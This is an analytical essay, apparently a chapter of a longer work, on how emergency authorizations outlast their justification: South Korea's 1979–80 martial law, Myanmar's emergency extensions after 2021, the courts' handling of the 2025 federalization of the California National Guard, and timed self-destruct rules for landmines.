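On October 26, 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee, who had ruled since 1961. The cabinet met at two the next morning. By four o'clock it had declared martial law everywhere except Jeju Island and put the army's chief of staff, Jeong Seung-hwa, in command of it, according to *Gwangju Uprising*, a history of the 1980 revolt. The prime minister, Choi Kyu-hah, became acting president.

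The government feared disorder at home and an attack from North Korea. The *United States Government Statement on the Events in Kwangju* (1989), which answers questions from South Korea's legislature, says that the army moved units to Seoul as a precaution and that Washington warned the North not to exploit the killing. Both dangers were plausible that week, but the declaration had no end date. It would last until the president lifted it, and the constitution required him to do so if a majority of the National Assembly demanded it. In December the Supreme Court declined to judge whether the declaration was justified.

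Chun was a major general who commanded the military's security agency. At 12:40 that first morning, Jeong had told him to take Kim into custody and investigate the murder. Under martial law, Chun then headed a joint investigation headquarters with authority over the police, the prosecutors and the intelligence agency that Kim had run. K-Developedia, an online archive on South Korea's development, calls him the "self-appointed" head of this body, so he may have taken more authority than Jeong meant to give him. But Jeong, his superior, had lawfully assigned him the murder inquiry.

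### The arrest of December 12

Chun's investigators wanted to know whether Kim had accomplices. Jeong had been in a nearby building at Kim's invitation when Park died, so the inquiry gave Chun a lawful reason to question him. Jeong was two ranks above Chun and could have ended his career. Breen (2010), a columnist in The Korea Times, describes Jeong as the man who now held the real power in the country.

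On the evening of December 12, Chun's men seized Jeong after a shoot-out with his guards. Defence minister Noh Jae-hyun heard the shots and fled to the nearby American base, according to San José State University's account of the coup. Chun's allies then brought troops into Seoul from positions facing North Korea. Some of these units belonged to a joint command under an American general, John Wickham, and nobody told him they were moving. By morning Chun's group controlled the army.

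As an investigator, Chun could question suspects, but he needed the president's approval to arrest Jeong, the martial law commander. He asked Choi for it that evening. Choi refused to sign until he had heard from his defence minister, and he signed at about five the next morning, hours after Jeong had been taken prisoner. Two days later, Chun told the American ambassador, William Gleysteen, that the incident was an accidental outgrowth of a legitimate investigation. That might explain a scuffle at Jeong's house, but it does not explain the front-line troops in the capital.

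### Nationwide martial law in May 1980

Choi released political prisoners and restored the civil rights of the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung, but he did not lift martial law or set a date for elections. In April 1980 Chun also became head of the civilian intelligence agency. Students began holding large protests, partly to demand an end to martial law.

By then the original reasons for martial law had weakened. According to the American statement, Washington never received information that the North intended to attack, and American officials did not consider the unrest serious enough for full martial law. On May 9 Chun told Gleysteen that the situation was not critical. Four days later he told Wickham that North Korea was secretly behind the students and might be about to invade. Wickham reported that this seemed "only a pretext for a move into the Blue House", the president's residence.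 Washington published the statement partly to defend its own conduct, which is a reason for caution about its claims of what it knew in advance. But the account of Chun's change of story draws on reports that Gleysteen and Wickham sent home at the time.

On May 16 student leaders suspended their protests until after an Assembly session planned for May 20, when many people expected members to demand an end to martial law. On the evening of May 17, with armed soldiers lining the corridors, the cabinet took a few minutes to extend martial law to the whole country. The extension took effect at 12:01 a.m. The army arrested Kim Dae-jung and other politicians, closed the universities and banned political activity. It also occupied the Assembly, the only body that could have forced the president to end martial law, leaving it unable to meet. The occupation took 98 soldiers, according to *Yoon*, an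 Asia Business Daily article comparing the operation with one in 2024.

### What the extension to Jeju changed

Martial law already covered almost all South Koreans, and the main legal effect of extending it to the last island was to change the chain of command. Under the martial law statute, the defence minister supervised the martial law commander as long as part of the country was outside martial law. Once it covered the whole country, the commander answered directly to the president, which left Choi as the only civilian above the army. Gleysteen had concluded in December that Choi's weak administration was unlikely ever to control the army.

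Losing the minister as a check made little practical difference, because by May the post belonged to Joo Young-bok, a former air force general who presided over the meeting of commanders that called for the extension. But the extension also took the cabinet out of decisions about martial law, and the Supreme Court of Korea later gave this weight in *Supreme Court Decision 96Do3376* (1997). The judges found that the nationwide extension was itself a threat because it put people's rights at risk and reduced the prime minister's authority, according to the legal blog thanktolaw. They also held that plotters can commit insurrection by stopping a state body from functioning properly "for some time", without abolishing it.

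In the south-western city of Gwangju, special forces attacked protesters on May 18. Residents took up arms, and the army retook the city on May 27. Estimates of civilian deaths run to several hundred. Chun took over a new committee that governed under martial law, Choi resigned in August, and Chun became president in September. Martial law ended on January 24, 1981. It had lasted 456 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tragic Martial Law and Comedic Martial Law*.

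The legal cover protected Chun for about 15 years. In December 1995 the Assembly passed a special law to allow prosecutions, and the Constitutional Court upheld it, although critics called it retroactive (Lee, *The Korean Constitutional Court and Kwangju Massacre*). In August 1996 a court convicted Chun and his successor as president, Roh Tae-woo, of insurrection, treason and corruption (West 1997, *Martial Lawlessness*). Chun's final sentence was life imprisonment, but he received a pardon in December 1997.

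### Myanmar's emergency clauses

Chun had to work with a martial law regime designed for other purposes, whereas Myanmar's army had drafted the 2008 constitution itself. In the English text, Constitute Project's *Myanmar 2008* (2008), section 417 lets the president declare a national emergency if someone tries to take over the country's sovereignty by "insurgency, violence and wrongful forcible means". He must first consult the National Defence and Security Council, in which officers and the army's nominees hold six of the 11 seats. Section 418 then requires him to transfer all legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief, and it suspends every legislature.

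Myanmar's constitution limits an emergency to one year. If the commander-in-chief has not finished his task, he can request more time, giving his reasons, and the authorities may "normally permit two extensions" of six months each. The president grants these and must report them to parliament, but once parliament's term has expired, section 425 leaves the decision to the council. An election must follow within six months of the emergency's end. An emergency declared in February 2021 should therefore normally have ended by February 2023, with an election by that August.

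The clauses on ending an emergency are weaker than these dates suggest. Each begins with the commander-in-chief reporting that he has accomplished his duties, and none specifies who governs if the extensions run out and he never files that report.

### February 1, 2021

The National League for Democracy, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won 79.5 percent of the elected seats in parliament in November 2020. The army alleged widespread fraud. The election commission, whose decisions are final under the constitution, found no errors large enough to discredit the result.

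On the morning the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained President Win Myint, Suu Kyi and other leaders. The army declared the presidency vacant and said Vice-President Myint Swe, its own nominee, was now acting president. Myint Swe convened the security council, declared an emergency and transferred all power to Min Aung Hlaing. The emergency order classified the election commission's failure to deal with the alleged fraud as "wrongful forcible means".

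In *Unconstitutionality of the 2021 Military Coup in Myanmar*, published by the democracy organization International IDEA, Noel finds a fault in every step. Detaining the president did not leave his office vacant. Only the council's military side attended, because the army had already detained some of the civilian members. Nobody informed parliament, although section 421 requires it. The army had not shown any fraud, and nothing in the constitution suggests that a flawed voter list amounts to a forcible seizure of the state.

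Noel also thinks the army probably chose the date deliberately. The old parliament's term ended on January 31 and the new one had not begun. The gap gave the army an excuse for not informing parliament. It also let the army use section 425, under which the council alone decides whether to extend emergency rule. A week after the coup, the new regime replaced the judges of the Constitutional Tribunal, which interprets the constitution.

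### Extending past the usual limit

The two ordinary extensions ran out on January 31, 2023. VOV World reported that Min Aung Hlaing acknowledged that section 425 provided for two, but said unusual conditions justified one more. The council met that day and agreed. According to Eleven Myanmar's *NDSC decides to extend country's State of Emergency by further six months* (2023), the regime argued that the word "normally" in section 425 means an exceptional situation calls for different treatment. Myint Swe asked the tribunal whether the extension was constitutional, and the tribunal replied that it was.

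The qualifier in section 425 must mean something, since a drafter who wanted an absolute limit could have left it out. But the section applies only to national emergencies, which are exceptional by definition. If an exceptional situation is enough to lift the limit, the limit can never bind. In Development Media Group's *Extension of emergency rule casts further doubt on election prospects*, the political analyst U Ye Tun said at the time that the section doesn't specify how many extensions are allowed in extraordinary situations. A veteran lawyer, U Gyi Myint, objected in Than Lwin Times (2023) that the tribunal had no standing to approve the extension, since no elected president or parliament had appointed its judges.

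The reasons for the emergency had also changed. In 2021 the army cited voter fraud. In 2023 Min Aung Hlaing wanted time to finish checking the voter rolls and to be able to hold an election in at least half of all districts, while the council said that "the security situation is not stable" (ConstitutionNet (2023)). Fighting had spread across much of the country because the army took power and shot protesters, so the army had helped create the instability that the council cited to keep emergency powers.

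The council extended the emergency every six months, for the last time in January 2025. JURIST's *Myanmar extends state of emergency day before military coup anniversary* (2025) summarizes the army's reason for that extension as ensuring "stability and peace". The council granted seven extensions in all, five more than usual, and the emergency lasted four and a half years.

### What replaced the emergency in 2025

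On July 31, 2025, the junta's spokesman, Zaw Min Tun, announced that the junta was ending the state of emergency so that the country could hold elections within six months (The Star, *Myanmar junta ends state of emergency in election run-up*, 2025). The six months matched the constitution's timetable. Min Aung Hlaing gave up two posts but stayed on as acting president and led both bodies that replaced the junta's council.

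The next day the junta declared a new state of emergency and martial law in 63 townships (International IDEA). It relied on sections 412 and 413, which provide for emergencies in particular areas and let the president give the commander-in-chief executive and judicial power there. The junta also suspended privacy protections nationwide again, allowing the authorities to search homes and arrest people without a warrant (Council on Foreign Relations).

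Min Aung Hlaing became president after an election that the main opposition could not contest. Ye Win Oo succeeded him as commander-in-chief in March 2026. In April the government put 60 townships under martial law for 90 days. In July it sent the renewal to the new parliament, which the army's allies control, and in October it renewed martial law again in 55 townships (VOV's *Myanmar gia hạn thiết quân luật thêm 90 ngày* (2026)). Ye Win Oo can delegate his powers to other officers, and military tribunals can sentence civilians to death.

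The local orders do sometimes end. DVB's *Myanmar military regime extends martial law in 55 townships* (2026) reports that the army dropped three townships from the list in October, saying that conditions there had returned to normal. Its troops had recaptured all three from armed opponents. But martial law still applies in 15 townships of western Myanmar controlled by the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, where the commander-in-chief has legal authority to govern but no means of doing so.

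### Whether the legal cover mattered

Both armies had previously taken power without emergency authority. Park Chung-hee's troops occupied Seoul in May 1961 and declared martial law afterwards. Burmese generals seized power in 1962 and again in 1988, setting aside the constitution both times. Min Aung Hlaing already commanded Myanmar's army the day before the coup of February 1, 2021, and could have sent soldiers to arrest the president without citing any section of the constitution.

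The current war supports this objection too. According to Burma News International's *Martial Law Extension Will Not Alter Chin State Conflict, Say Resistance Leaders* (2026), the April decree covered seven of Chin State's nine townships but not Hakha, the state capital, which the army's aircraft bombed regularly. The resistance leaders quoted are fighting the army and have reason to belittle its laws, but the bombing of a place outside the decree is good evidence that the army does not need a decree to use force.

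A coup also depends on thousands of people who are not in the plot. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argues that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. If he is right, a legal claim can help plotters even when few people believe it. When an order comes through the usual channels from someone entitled to give it, each officer expects the others to obey. If the forces were machines that could not refuse orders, plotters would not need to create this expectation.

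December 12 fits this account fairly well, because the outcome was in doubt for hours. Jang Tae-wan, who commanded the capital's garrison, wanted to attack Chun's group with tanks, but his subordinates sided with Chun. The army's deputy chief hesitated to summon other units. Officers who wanted to stay out of the fight could tell themselves that Chun was arresting a murder suspect.

But Chun also had advantages that did not come from martial law. His closest allies belonged to Hanahoe, a secret society of officers. His security command, which he had led since before Park's death, had agents throughout the armed forces and kept files on every officer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chon tightens his firm grip on country* (1980) called the command "his real base of power". His martial law post as investigator probably mattered most at the beginning, when it put rival agencies under him and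 gave him a reason to go after Jeong. He relied on it much less once he controlled the army.

Korean soldiers and police did not always obey. In 1948 a regiment mutinied rather than go to Jeju to put down an uprising (The Korea Times, 2025). In May 1980 Ahn Byung-ha, the police chief of the province around Gwangju, refused to let his officers use guns on protesters, and the military removed and tortured him. That month Wickham warned a Korean general that using soldiers against the city might cause a mutiny in the army. None occurred, and most units followed their orders.

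Myanmar's generals needed less help from the law to take power. They acted through an existing chain of command, had no rival faction to win over, and had already arrested the president when the emergency was declared. Hundreds of thousands of teachers, doctors and officials went on strike despite the emergency order, and thousands of soldiers and police later deserted, but the army as a whole held together. The emergency clauses gave judges and officials who stayed at work a text to cite, and gave foreign governments a date for a promised election. The junta had to explain itself every six months because of the time limit, but there is no sign that the limit shortened the emergency.

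South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol held office lawfully and could cite a constitutional procedure when he declared martial law on December 3, 2024. He sent about 300 soldiers to the National Assembly, three times as many as Chun's group had used. Many of them hung back, and legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. Much the same rule had allowed such a vote in 1980, but the Assembly did not manage to meet then. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026. Judges also rejected officers' defence that they had followed orders, and in August Kim Hyun-tae, who had led special forces into the building, received 12 years (Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026)).

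## The 2025 order that federalized the California National Guard

In June 2025, President Trump called up the California National Guard, part-time soldiers whom the state's governor normally commands, for 60 days. His administration then extended the call-up twice and argued that judges could not review whether the reason for it still existed. The deployment in Los Angeles lasted until December, when the courts ended it, whereas South Korea's legislators had ended Yoon's martial law by vote within hours.

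### The memorandum of June 7

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began raids across Los Angeles on June 6, 2025, and protests followed, some of them violent. The next day Trump signed a memorandum under section 12406 of the military code, which lets a president take state Guard members into federal service, or "federalize" them. Congress limited this power to cases where there is a foreign invasion or the danger of one, there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or the president "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

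Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest account of what happened next in *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued that December. Trump's memorandum did not mention Los Angeles or California. In it, he directed the secretary of defense to choose units together with "the Governors of the States" and set the length of service at "60 days or at the discretion of the Secretary of Defense". Zinshteyn (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, pointed out in June 2025 that the memorandum technically covered the Guard of every state. Other states told Breyer the same thing that month.

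Congress gave this power to the president, and Trump delegated it to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The order set a 60-day limit but let Hegseth, the official using the troops, choose a different end date.

Hegseth called up 2,000 members of the California Guard for 60 days, and another 2,000 two days later. Soldiers were in Los Angeles by June 8. California sued on June 9, and on June 12 Breyer ruled that none of the three conditions existed and ordered the troops returned to Governor Gavin Newsom. A panel of the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order a week later, so the troops stayed under federal command. The panel rejected the government's claim that judges could not review the call-up, but it told them to ask only whether the president had made "a colorable assessment of the facts and law", meaning a plausible one, within a "range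 of honest judgment". It found that protesters throwing objects at ICE vehicles was enough to meet that test.

### From 4,000 soldiers to 300

The protests soon shrank. A California Highway Patrol officer stated under oath that he knew of no large protest in the Los Angeles area after June 19, and a city police official described gatherings that often numbered a few dozen people, which the police handled without help. Hegseth released 150 soldiers at the start of July and directed the release of 1,350 more on July 30, which left about 300. He wrote "Thanks Gavin!" by hand on the memorandum recording that decision. In mid-August Kristi Noem, whose department includes ICE, announced that the operation had succeeded, with 4,481 arrests in the area since June 6.

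On August 5, a day before the 60 days ran out, the administration ordered 300 of the California Guard members to serve 90 more days, until November 4. On October 16 Hegseth extended their service again, to February 2, 2026, which lengthened the original 60-day call-up to 240 days.

The two later orders gave very general reasons. The August order cited the protection of "federal functions, personnel, and property", and the October order cited a request from the Department of Homeland Security for much the same protection. Neither order described anything happening in Los Angeles at the time.

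### Portland and Chicago

The governor of Oregon declined to mobilize the state's Guard to protect an ICE building in Portland. On September 28 Hegseth federalized 200 of its members anyway. He maintained that he needed no new presidential memorandum because he was further implementing the one from June 7. Trump had signed that memorandum 113 days earlier in response to protests in California, and the 60 days it specified had passed in August.

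This stretched the order, and its wording made that easy. Section 12406 sets factual conditions, and nothing that happened in Los Angeles in June could show that federal officers were unable to do their work in Portland in September. Hegseth could answer that the president had deliberately left the place open, and that an official who foresees trouble in several cities may reasonably write one order for all of them, but neither point would show that the conditions were met in Portland.

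The administration also sent some of the California troops to other states. On October 4 Judge Karin Immergut temporarily blocked the use of Oregon's Guard in Portland. The next day the administration sent 200 of the remaining 300 Californians to Oregon, since her order did not cover them, and she issued a second order that day barring the deployment of any state's Guard there. On October 7, fourteen California soldiers went from Oregon to Illinois to train Guard members there. Hegseth had federalized those members, over the Illinois governor's objection, to protect federal staff and buildings in and around Chicago.

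Soldiers already in federal service could thus be sent to another state as soon as a judge blocked the use of that state's own Guard. Breyer called the result "a national police force made up of state troops". His phrase fits what the government's legal theory would permit better than what 200 soldiers did in Oregon. They were still stationed in Portland at the end of October, but according to the Associated Press, as cited in Newser's *Trump Gives Up on 3 National Guard Deployments*, lawsuits kept the Guard off the streets there and in Chicago.

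### The government's case on duration

California challenged the August order on September 2 and later challenged the October order. The Justice Department argued in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Renewed Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that courts may not review the continuation of a valid call-up at all.

Under section 12406, a president "may call" the Guard into service "whenever" one of the conditions holds. The department's lawyers argued that the condition had to hold only at the time of the call. The 300 Californians had been in federal service since June, so keeping them there, they argued, was not a call. The lawyers also said that California could not name one soldier whom Hegseth had newly federalized in the state after June.

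The next section of the code, 12407, covers how long the Guard serves. It lets the president specify a period in the call, and the soldiers serve for that term unless he releases them sooner. The only outer limit is that nobody serves past the end of an enlistment or commission, a limit that armed machines would not have.

In 1903 Congress allowed a president to call up state militias "for a period not exceeding nine months". It removed that limit in 1908 and has not restored it, although it has amended the law several times since. The lawyers concluded from this history that Congress had chosen to leave duration to the president. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that judges cannot review a decision that a statute commits to the president's discretion.

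They also argued that deciding when to withdraw troops means judging whether trouble will return once they have gone, which a commander on the spot can do better than a judge. If the conditions had to hold throughout a mission, a state could sue on any day of it. The administration had meanwhile cut the force from about 4,000 to 300 and planned to keep only 100, which a government that wanted to occupy a city would be unlikely to do.

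In the Ninth Circuit, Judge Eric Miller asked the government's lawyers whether there was any limit on how long the soldiers could remain federalized, and they said there was none. Judge Mark Bennett gave the example of George Washington calling up militia against the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt of the 1790s. He suggested that, under the government's argument, a president could have kept that militia forever without review, long after the revolt had ended.

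### Breyer's answer

Breyer ruled for California on December 10. He called the claim that all extensions were beyond review "shocking", but he agreed with the government on the text of section 12407. He wrote that the section lets a president choose a period and sets no maximum.

Breyer disagreed about what an extension is. Under section 12407, soldiers' service ends when their specified term does. Keeping them or bringing them back requires some legal power, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute deals specifically with extensions. The only available power is the one in section 12406, which comes with conditions. The administration's August and October orders supported this reading, since both referred to soldiers "called into Federal service" under that section. In a footnote, Breyer asked why the administration kept issuing new orders if the June memorandum had been enough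 by itself.

The conditions therefore had to hold on August 5 and again on October 16. Breyer stressed that Congress let a president act when he "is" unable to execute the laws, not when he "was". Immergut had made the same point in the Oregon case, writing that an emergency is not "a ghost that continues to persist once it has passed".

This reasoning is strong for a call-up with an end date but harder to apply to one without. Breyer acknowledged that Trump's memorandum could be read as open-ended because it mentioned the secretary's discretion, but he relied on Hegseth's narrower order, which set only a 60-day term. If Hegseth had copied the president's phrase, California would have had no August order to challenge.

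Breyer thought the state could still have sued in that case, citing the history of the 1908 amendment. Congress dropped the nine-month cap so that the Guard could respond fully to emergencies. Robert Shaw Oliver, the acting secretary of war, said then that soldiers would serve "until the necessity for their employment no longer exists". On this view, Congress replaced a fixed time limit with a factual condition, and a governor may sue when that condition no longer holds. This resembles Justice Holmes's idea that an emergency law can lapse when the facts change. But an official's remark in a committee report is weaker support than the text of a statute, and this part of the opinion did not decide the case.

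The old nine-month cap would not have helped California, because nine months from June 7, 2025 ends in March 2026, a month after the last extension was due to expire.

### Success as a reason to stay

By November both sides agreed that Los Angeles had become calmer. The federal government credited the soldiers and argued that the calm might not last if they left, much as El Salvador's government argues for keeping its state of exception. California replied that a call-up is meant to end the emergency, so its success cannot prove that the emergency continues. Breyer agreed and described the federal government's reasoning as a feedback loop in which federalization would justify more federalization.

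Breyer had evidence about whether the soldiers were still needed, although soldiers can deter unrest and a judge cannot observe what would have happened without them. By August, the Guard was not assisting with any ICE field operations. On October 18, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against Trump in Los Angeles, and the police managed with their normal resources. That month, Hegseth himself sent two-thirds of the remaining soldiers to another state.

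The government had some incidents to cite. On July 10 a crowd at a cannabis farm in Camarillo, 50 miles from Los Angeles, threw rocks at federal agents, and Guard soldiers helped form a perimeter. In October a man threatened an officer at a federal building in Los Angeles, and the next day a protester damaged another officer's eyes with a laser. On December 1 a man threw two unlit petrol bombs at a federal building and injured nobody. Breyer treated these as crimes that police could deal with, and found no plausible basis for concluding they prevented the president from enforcing the law.

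He also rejected the argument that a continuing risk was enough, because Congress had included "danger" in the conditions on invasion and rebellion but left it out of the one on executing the laws. Some risk of violence exists at any protest, so a permission based on risk alone would never lose its justification.

Breyer ordered the administration to stop deploying the California Guard in Los Angeles and to return it to Newsom. He delayed the order until December 15 to allow an appeal.

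### *Trump v. Illinois* and the end of the call-up

On December 12, the Ninth Circuit temporarily suspended the part of the ruling that returned command to Newsom but let the rest take effect. The soldiers left their posts in Los Angeles in mid-December but remained federal troops, according to the California Attorney General's Office. The administration could presumably have sent them elsewhere.

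The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter on a different ground on December 23, when it refused the administration's request in *Trump v. Illinois* to lift an order blocking the Guard's deployment around Chicago. The justices concluded that "regular forces" in section 12406 probably means the regular armed forces, not civilian agencies such as ICE. On that reading, a president who relies on the third condition must be unable to enforce the law even with the standing military.

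Almost nobody raised this point in the California case at first. In June, Breyer gave the phrase little attention and the Ninth Circuit panel gave it none. When the appeals court refused in October to rehear the panel's decision, Judge Marsha Berzon complained that the panel had given the words no role. By December, Breyer had adopted the military reading as an alternative ground. He noted that California had more than 160,000 active-duty service members and that the government had not tried to show they would struggle to handle a few dozen protesters.

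*Trump v. Illinois* concerned a first call-up, and the justices did not decide whether courts may review extensions. The decision affected the California orders more than a ruling on duration would have, because it undermined the June call-up and everything that followed from it. The justices were ruling on an interim request, so they reached only a probable conclusion.

The same day, the Ninth Circuit told the administration to explain why the troops should remain federalized. On December 30 the government's lawyers withdrew their request to keep them, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) order of December 31, and the judges lifted the suspension. Newsom regained command of all the state's Guard 207 days after Trump's memorandum. Trump announced that he was ending the deployments in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago. Newser quotes him as adding, "We will come back, perhaps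 in a much different and stronger form".

Ending a call-up takes days even after everyone agrees to it. In January 2026 the government told the Ninth Circuit (2026) that the Oregon soldiers were on their way to Fort Bliss in Texas, where releasing them would take another 7 to 14 days.

### The rulings of 2026

The administration then moved to dismiss its own appeals in the Ninth Circuit, one about the June call-up and the other about the later orders. California opposed the move in *Plaintiffs appellees opposition to motion to dismiss* (2026), asking for a ruling to guide lower courts because the same questions would come up again. The judges granted the government's request in the Oregon case on February 17. That left Immergut's permanent ban on the Portland deployment in place, as Wilson (2026) had explained in *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard*.

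On October 23, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 against the June call-up. It upheld Breyer's original order and found that Trump had lacked the authority for the deployment, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that a Trump appointee cast the deciding vote. The panel also rejected the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles. Newsom's office, in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), quoted the panel's finding that the claim did not meet even the lenient test from June 2025, "a colorable assessment".

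In his commentary *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, law professor Somin (2026) considers the decision important because it confirms that judges can review such call-ups and owe the president only limited deference. He notes that it had little immediate effect because the soldiers had gone home months before. The ruling dealt with the first call-up, so Breyer's December 2025 order is still the fullest judicial answer on extensions. That order is a trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts need not follow.

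### Why California could win, and how long it took

California had a clear injury, unlike most challengers in disputes over the 2001 war authorization and the 60-day war limit. Newsom commands the state's Guard under the California constitution, and every day of federal service took soldiers away from him.

The end dates also helped California. Each time one approached, Hegseth had to issue another order with a date and a reason, and the state could compare that reason with conditions in the city on that date. California's complaint of June 9 had already asked the court to rule on the memorandum "and any future orders", and Breyer cited those words when the government objected that the lawsuit did not cover the extensions. Hegseth was renewing his own permission, much as a president renews a national emergency, but his orders became evidence in court, whereas Congress has usually ignored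 presidents' renewal notices.

The facts were also public. Police officers could testify about the size of protests that anyone could have watched, and the administration had announced its own success. By contrast, the government kept its list of al-Qaeda's "associated forces" secret, and a judge reviewing a strike in Yemen would have had no comparable testimony.

Even with these advantages, the courts were slow. California asked Breyer to block the August order on September 2. A week later he paused the request because he was unsure whether he could act while the June dispute was on appeal. He resumed work on November 4, after the Ninth Circuit told him he could, and the August order expired that same day. He ruled on December 10, 99 days after the request, which had originally challenged a 90-day order. When short orders are renewed, each may expire before a judge decides whether it was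 lawful, with the next one already in force.

The suit also worked only because the administration obeyed the judges, even as it looked for ways around their orders, such as sending California Guard members to Portland. An official willing to ignore the courts could have kept the soldiers past December 31, at least until they refused to serve.

California had asked Breyer to forbid any future call-up based on the same events. He declined, because a president is entitled to deference and circumstances change. If Trump federalizes the state's Guard again, Newsom or his successor will have to bring a new challenge.

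## Mines and autonomous weapons with built-in time limits

California regained control of its National Guard because officials obeyed the judges who ruled against them. A landmine with a self-destruct timer stops working at a set time without anyone having to obey an order, even if the army that laid it wants it to stay active.

Landmines are the oldest machines in common use that act on a standing authorization. An army lays a mine once, and it explodes under whoever sets it off, whether that night or thirty years later. The army is the grantor, and the mine takes the place of the holder. The mine's permission consists of a trigger and a location. It includes no purpose or factual condition, so it goes stale as soon as the fighting moves elsewhere. Burak Oktenli points out in his Modern War Institute article that legal authority always stays with commanders and operators, while a weapon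 has only an "engineering permission state", the set of actions its software can carry out without fresh human input.

### Drifting mines and the Hague rule of 1907

Naval mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking boats after Russia and Japan made peace. In 1907 a conference at The Hague adopted a convention on sea mines. Its text, published by the US State Department, forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

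This rule ties the end of the permission to the loss of control, not to a calendar date. Someone can warn a neutral ship away from a drifting mine only while a crew is watching the mine.

The convention is looser about anchored mines that stay in place. Countries at war promise only to "do their utmost" to make these harmless "within a limited time", which it does not define. The convention also binds them only if every country in the war has joined. A journal article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, and that it does not cover modern mines that detect a ship without contact. It has still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

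The convention has a weak expiry rule of its own. It was to run for seven years and then continue unless a country withdrew, and its parties promised to reopen the subject before the seven years ended. The peace conference they were expecting never met, and the convention has stayed in force.

### Thirty days and 120 days

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, sets time limits for antipersonnel mines, the kind that people set off. The limits apply to all such mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and to hand-laid ones outside a marked and guarded area. Each mine must have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that disables it when something it needs, such as a battery, runs out. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work 120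 days after it is laid.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines. The protocol lets up to 1,000 fail to self-destruct by day 30 and up to 10 still work on day 120. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000. The protocol sets no limit between day 30 and day 120, so a farmer who returns on day 31 could be walking among as many as 1,000 live mines. Even ten working mines are a serious problem, because nobody knows which ten they are and deminers have to search the whole field.

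Under the protocol, an army may lay mines by hand without timers if it fences off the area, has soldiers watch it, and clears the mines before leaving. Continuous human supervision can thus take the place of a timer.

For anti-vehicle mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, the drafters wanted something closer to a factual condition. "To the extent feasible", such a mine should stop working once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which the army placed it. But no mine can detect that its purpose has ended, so its designers have to guess how long the purpose will last and set a timer.

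### How well the timers have worked

Most American self-destructing mines run for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report on the 1991 Gulf War by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Pentagon told the auditors that 99.99 percent of them self-destruct as intended. That would mean one failure among 10,000 mines, while the protocol allows 1,000 at 30 days. The Washington Times (2020) reported that officials that year put the chance of an antipersonnel mine still being active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. At that rate, fields of 10,000 mines would on average leave about one live mine for every 17 fields.

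American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, so the 99.99 percent figure implies about 12 failures. A contractor who cleared part of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported a very large number of American duds, counting both mines and cluster munitions. The Pentagon called the contractor's report inaccurate but gave GAO no data to challenge it. FCNL reads GAO's report as showing that the mines failed at 150 times the claimed rate.

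A failure rate of 1.5 percent would mean 150 mines out of 10,000, well within the protocol's 30-day limit. Some of those mines would also have been harmless, because a mine that fails to explode can still run out of battery. The evidence from Kuwait therefore discredits the Pentagon's figure much more clearly than it shows how many mines stayed dangerous. Records were poor, and the auditors found no proof that the mines had affected the enemy. Some American commanders had been reluctant to use mines on ground their own troops might have to cross.

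### American policy since December 2025

The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids antipersonnel mines whether or not they have timers. The Biden administration had barred the use of antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, dropped that restriction and issued an interim policy in a memorandum of December 2, 2025.

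Under the interim policy, American forces may use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. The policy is stricter than the protocol because this rule also covers hand-laid mines. It sets no express geographic limits. Combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American forces in each region, may approve the mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and they then notify the secretary as soon as practicable.

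Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the memorandum, ordered a review due within 90 days, on March 2, 2026. Every mine used under the interim rules has an end date, but the rules themselves continue until he signs a new policy, however late that is.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian state media showed what three weapons experts identified as BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines, part of the American Gator system. CBS News could not verify the images, and the US military command for the region declined to comment. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Gator mines. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), dated April 3, describes images of the mines near villages. It asks whether American forces laid them and what current policy is.

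The memorandum also encourages the military to acquire systems that operators can switch on remotely when a threat is imminent or probable and switch off "when the threat subsides". Such a weapon would be tied more directly than a timed mine to the threat that justifies it, but only if someone notices that the threat has passed and sends the signal.

Sampson (2026) reported in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* that a driverless launcher laid two minefields without human assistance during trials in Michigan in May 2026. Its dispenser can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres.

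### Directive 3000.09

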